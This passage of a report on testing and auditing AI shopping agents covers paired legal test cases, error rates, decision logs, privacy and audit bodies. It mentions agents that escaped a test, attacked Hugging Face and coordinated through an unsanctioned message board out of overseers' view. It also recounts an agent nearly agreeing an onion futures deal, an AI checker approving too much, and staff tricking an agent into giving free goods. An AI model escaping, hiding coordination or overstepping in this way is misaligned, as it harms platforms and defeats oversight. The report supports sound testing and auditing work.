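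*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) examines when an agent should buy without asking. The agent sees a product, the shopper's history and the return policy, then either stops, asks a question, or picks a point on a scale from recommending the product to purchasing it. In one version, the agent is also told that the user wants the purchase completed without interruptions "unless truly necessary". Another version leaves this out. A legal test could make the same comparison to find out whether agents place more illegal orders when their instructions push them to finish.

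Kolt and colleagues call for evaluations of how accurately AI systems determine the relevant jurisdiction. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* explains why systems might do badly at this. Connecting factors such as habitual residence leave room for judgement, and the right answer depends on which version of a law was in force at the time. The paper argues this from legal doctrine and does not test any models.

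### The onion contract

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claudius, an AI agent that ran small shops in the company's offices. An engineer asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Claudius and its AI manager, Seymour Cash, were ready to agree. Seymour Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

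This single incident involved a seller's agent and only one country's law, so it is not evidence of how agents choose between countries' laws. It does show that a list of banned goods can miss legal problems, because onions are legal and the concern was the type of contract. The employee may also have been wrong, since the Act prohibits onion futures made on an exchange or under its rules, and a private deal in an office arguably falls outside it. Lawyers should therefore set the correct answers in a legal test.

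Seymour Cash was a poor safeguard. It ran on the same model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, had many of the same blind spots. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. If a provider uses a second copy of its model to check legality, that copy could repeat the first one's mistakes.

Fixed procedures worked better. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, and Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes. Claudius also had no means of paying, so a human had to approve every purchase.

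### A test built from pairs

A direct test could use pairs of orders that differ in one fact. The examples below draw on rules from earlier sections.

| Fact that changes | The agent should buy | The agent should decline |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Pepper spray sent to a Berlin hotel for use there | The same can sent to a Dublin flat |
| Date | Russian gold coin exported in 2021, for an Irish citizen in Istanbul | The same type of coin exported in 2025 |
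| Quantity | One pack of a non-prescription medicine from a Dutch pharmacy, for a patient in Berlin | 200 packs |
| User's status | Test-marked spray for a 30-year-old in Munich | The same spray for a 13-year-old |

The date matters for the coin because the EU's ban covers gold exported from Russia after 22 July 2022.

Other pairs should change a fact that makes no legal difference. The Irishwoman in Munich might pay for her can with a German card and then an Irish one, and the agent should buy it both times. Changing only a customer's name or language would show whether the agent treats people differently because they seem foreign.

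The agent should get credit only if it handles both orders in a pair correctly. A filter that blocks the words "pepper spray" gets the Dublin order right and the Berlin order wrong, while an agent that buys everything does the opposite. Each would score 50% if the orders were graded separately, but scores zero when they are graded as a pair.

Two lawyers from each relevant country could answer every test case independently, citing the law and the date, and a third could settle disagreements. Cases the third lawyer can't settle belong in a separate group, where the agent should ask a question or explain the doubt. The lawyers would have to review the answers whenever a law changed.

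Test requests should sound like those of real customers. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes the shopper to the agent in words, without numerical limits, because people may well delegate their shopping that way. A legal test should include indirect requests such as "something to keep me safe on the walk home" as well as direct ones such as "pepper spray". It should also keep some cases secret, as Lichkovski and colleagues do, so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

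The provider can run most of the test in simulated shops, which avoids shipping prohibited goods such as weapons. It should test the whole product, including the rules engine and the payment step, because the system can place the wrong order even when the model gives the right legal answer.

### Why one accuracy score misleads

Suppose users place 10,000 orders, 1% of them illegal, and the agent's check is right 95% of the time for both legal and illegal orders.

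| | Agent buys | Agent refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal orders | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Lawful orders | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,410 | 590 | 10,000 |

The check misses 5 of the 100 illegal orders and refuses 495 of the 9,900 lawful ones. It is 95% accurate, but about five in six of its refusals are wrong because lawful orders are so much more common. An agent with no check would be 99% accurate on the same orders, even though it would buy all 100 illegal items.

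A test should report both the share of illegal orders that the agent places and the share of lawful orders that it refuses. It should also separate serious mistakes from minor ones. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, excludes lesser faults, such as badly formatted output, from its main violation rate. A legal test could similarly count needless questions and wrong citations separately from illegal purchases, and the loss of a cheese separately from the illegal purchase of a firearm.

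The provider could send the 590 refused orders to a second check. If that check were also 95% accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, wrongful refusals would fall from 495 to about 25. But it would also let through about 5 of the 95 illegal orders that the first check had stopped, roughly doubling the number of illegal purchases. For weapons, the provider should accept more wrongful refusals or have a person do the second check.

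### What a perfect score proves

An agent that makes no illegal purchases in a test may still make them in use. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

If an agent makes no purchases in 300 illegal test orders, the true rate at which it fulfils illegal orders could still be as high as 1%. If users then placed a million orders, of which 10,000 were illegal, the agent might buy up to 100 illegal items. The provider would need about 3,000 illegal test orders without a purchase to lower the upper limit on the rate to 0.1%. Lawful orders do not count towards these totals because they give the agent no opportunity to make an illegal purchase.

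Running the same order ten times isn't the same as running ten independent trials. In Lichkovski and colleagues' results, the simple margin of error for Qwen3 8B's score was about 3 percentage points, but it grew to about 8 when the calculation allowed for related requests. The 3/n rule also covers only orders like those in the test, so the provider learns little about medicine orders from 3,000 clean trials with weapons.

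The provider should rerun the test whenever the model, the agent's instructions or the legal tables change, because any of these changes can make an old result obsolete. It should also keep checking real orders.

### What should the log contain?

To check a real order, an outsider has to be able to reconstruct the decision. For the Dublin refusal, the log could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
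|---|---|
| Facts used | Pepper spray labelled for animals; German shop; final destination Dublin; no import licence or firearm certificate |
| Source of each fact | Saved copy of the product page; user's address; user's messages |
| Software | Versions of the model, its instructions and the rules engine |
| Rule version | Irish weapons table in use on the day of the order |
| Source of law | Firearms Act 1925, sections 2 and 17, and the date someone last checked them |
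| Result | Sale lawful; import and possession unlawful; order refused |
| Approval | None requested; copy of the refusal message |

If the agent had bought something, the approval entry would show what the user saw on screen, when they confirmed the order and which purchase mandate covered it. The log needs a saved copy of the product page because the shop may change the page later.

A language model may read the same page differently a second time, so an auditor can't expect to reproduce the whole decision. But the auditor can compare the recorded facts with the saved page, then enter those facts into the recorded version of the rules engine, which should return the same result. These checks would show whether the model misread the listing or the legal table was wrong.

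Every order has to pass through the rules engine and the payment software, so they should write the log instead of the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents in a test had escaped and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, a follow-up investigation found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. A log that relied on those agents to report their own actions might have missed this traffic.

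A dispute may require the shop's and the bank's records as well as the provider's. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI代理人擅自購物爭議浮現 美國推專法規範授權* that current systems have trouble linking a user's instruction to the agent's final action across companies. A shared order number would help connect the records. The provider could also store a digital fingerprint of the previous entry with each new one in its log, so that an auditor would notice later changes.

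### A list of what people tried to buy

A detailed log is also a privacy risk, especially because it includes refused orders. A shop usually knows only what a customer bought or looked at there, but the provider's log could show that a woman in Dublin wanted pepper spray, that someone in Louisiana asked about abortion pills, or that a reader wanted a novel their government had banned. Police or a hostile government could demand the log, and a thief could use it for blackmail.

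EU law treats some of this information as sensitive. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. The General Data Protection Regulation also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

Without a log, a user who made an honest mistake might be unable to prove it, and a provider could hide a badly designed check. A reasonable compromise would be for the provider to keep the full record for a limited period, such as six months, and let the user download it. After that, the provider could delete the name, address and messages but keep the product, the countries, the rule version and the result, since auditors looking for patterns rarely need to know who the customer was.

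Users may also want to delete an entry immediately. The provider could erase the contents but keep the fingerprint, so an auditor could see that an entry had existed but could not read it. This would sometimes destroy evidence of a crime. That loss seems acceptable for refused orders, because no goods changed hands and the alternative is to store everyone's rejected requests in case the police want them.

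### What do lawmakers require?

The most relevant proposal in the United States is the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026 and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would give users the right to send agents to large online platforms. In return, agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and keep what Davis Wright Tremaine describes as real-time auditable records. Users could see these records on request, except for any they had told the agent to delete. The draft would also prohibit providers from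 keeping user data for advertising, profiling or sale.

The draft does not specifically require checking whether goods are legal. It would prohibit an agent from acting in a way that causes the user "any reasonably foreseeable harm", and sending someone a prohibited weapon would probably qualify. But its duties apply to agents authorised to deal with platforms that have more than 50 million US customers, and the small German shop in the Dublin order is far below that size.

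The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, would identify or write technical standards for delegating authority to agents and for auditable records of their actions. 何 reports that in February NIST published a draft concept paper on the related questions of agents' identity and permissions. Such standards could help an auditor establish which agent acted and who authorised it, but the records would not show whether the agent had applied the right country's law unless NIST added fields for the destination and the legal source.

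The EU's AI Act requires logs for some AI systems, but probably not for ordinary shopping agents. It classifies AI systems by risk rather than by whether they are agents, as the news site Forkast explains. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, but not buying consumer goods. An agent that also assessed whether its user could afford a loan might count as high-risk for that function. Any requirement to log the Dublin order would probably have to come from the provider's own policy or another law.

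### Who should do the audit?

The provider has the best access, since it can inspect every order and repeat a test overnight. It also has the strongest reason to overlook problems, because it may earn money from completed purchases and would have to pay to fix any faults. The provider's own tests are necessary, but others should test the agent too.

Card networks could require testing before they approve an agent, and could withdraw approval after repeated violations, much as they can already make an acquirer pay for an outside audit. Networks usually can't see the goods, so they would need access to the provider's log. They might also care more about their reputation than about whether agents refuse lawful orders.

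Regulators have powers that private auditors lack. EU consumer authorities can make test purchases, under a false identity if necessary, which could expose an agent that misleads users about what is legal. For example, an Irish authority could ask the agent to buy pepper spray, then stop the purchase before the order went through. But each authority mainly knows its own country's law, and a consumer authority may not enforce weapons law at all.

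Independent testers can compare several providers and publish the results. They may also find problems that insiders no longer look for. When Anthropic's employees slowed down after months of trying to trick Claudius, the company handed the agent to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get free goods.

The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would let the FTC recognise independent certification bodies. No single agent provider or large platform could own or control a certification body, or supply most of its revenue. A body paid equally by ten providers would meet the revenue condition but could still be reluctant to fail any of them. A certificate would create a presumption that the provider had met its duties under the Act, so a weak certifier could make enforcement harder.

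An independent tester should hold the secret test cases and publish both error rates. Regulators should be able to demand the log when something goes wrong. The providers could pay for the tests through a common fund, so that none of them chooses or directly pays its own tester. Lawyers in each country would have to keep the correct answers to the test cases up to date, which would probably cost more than running the agents.
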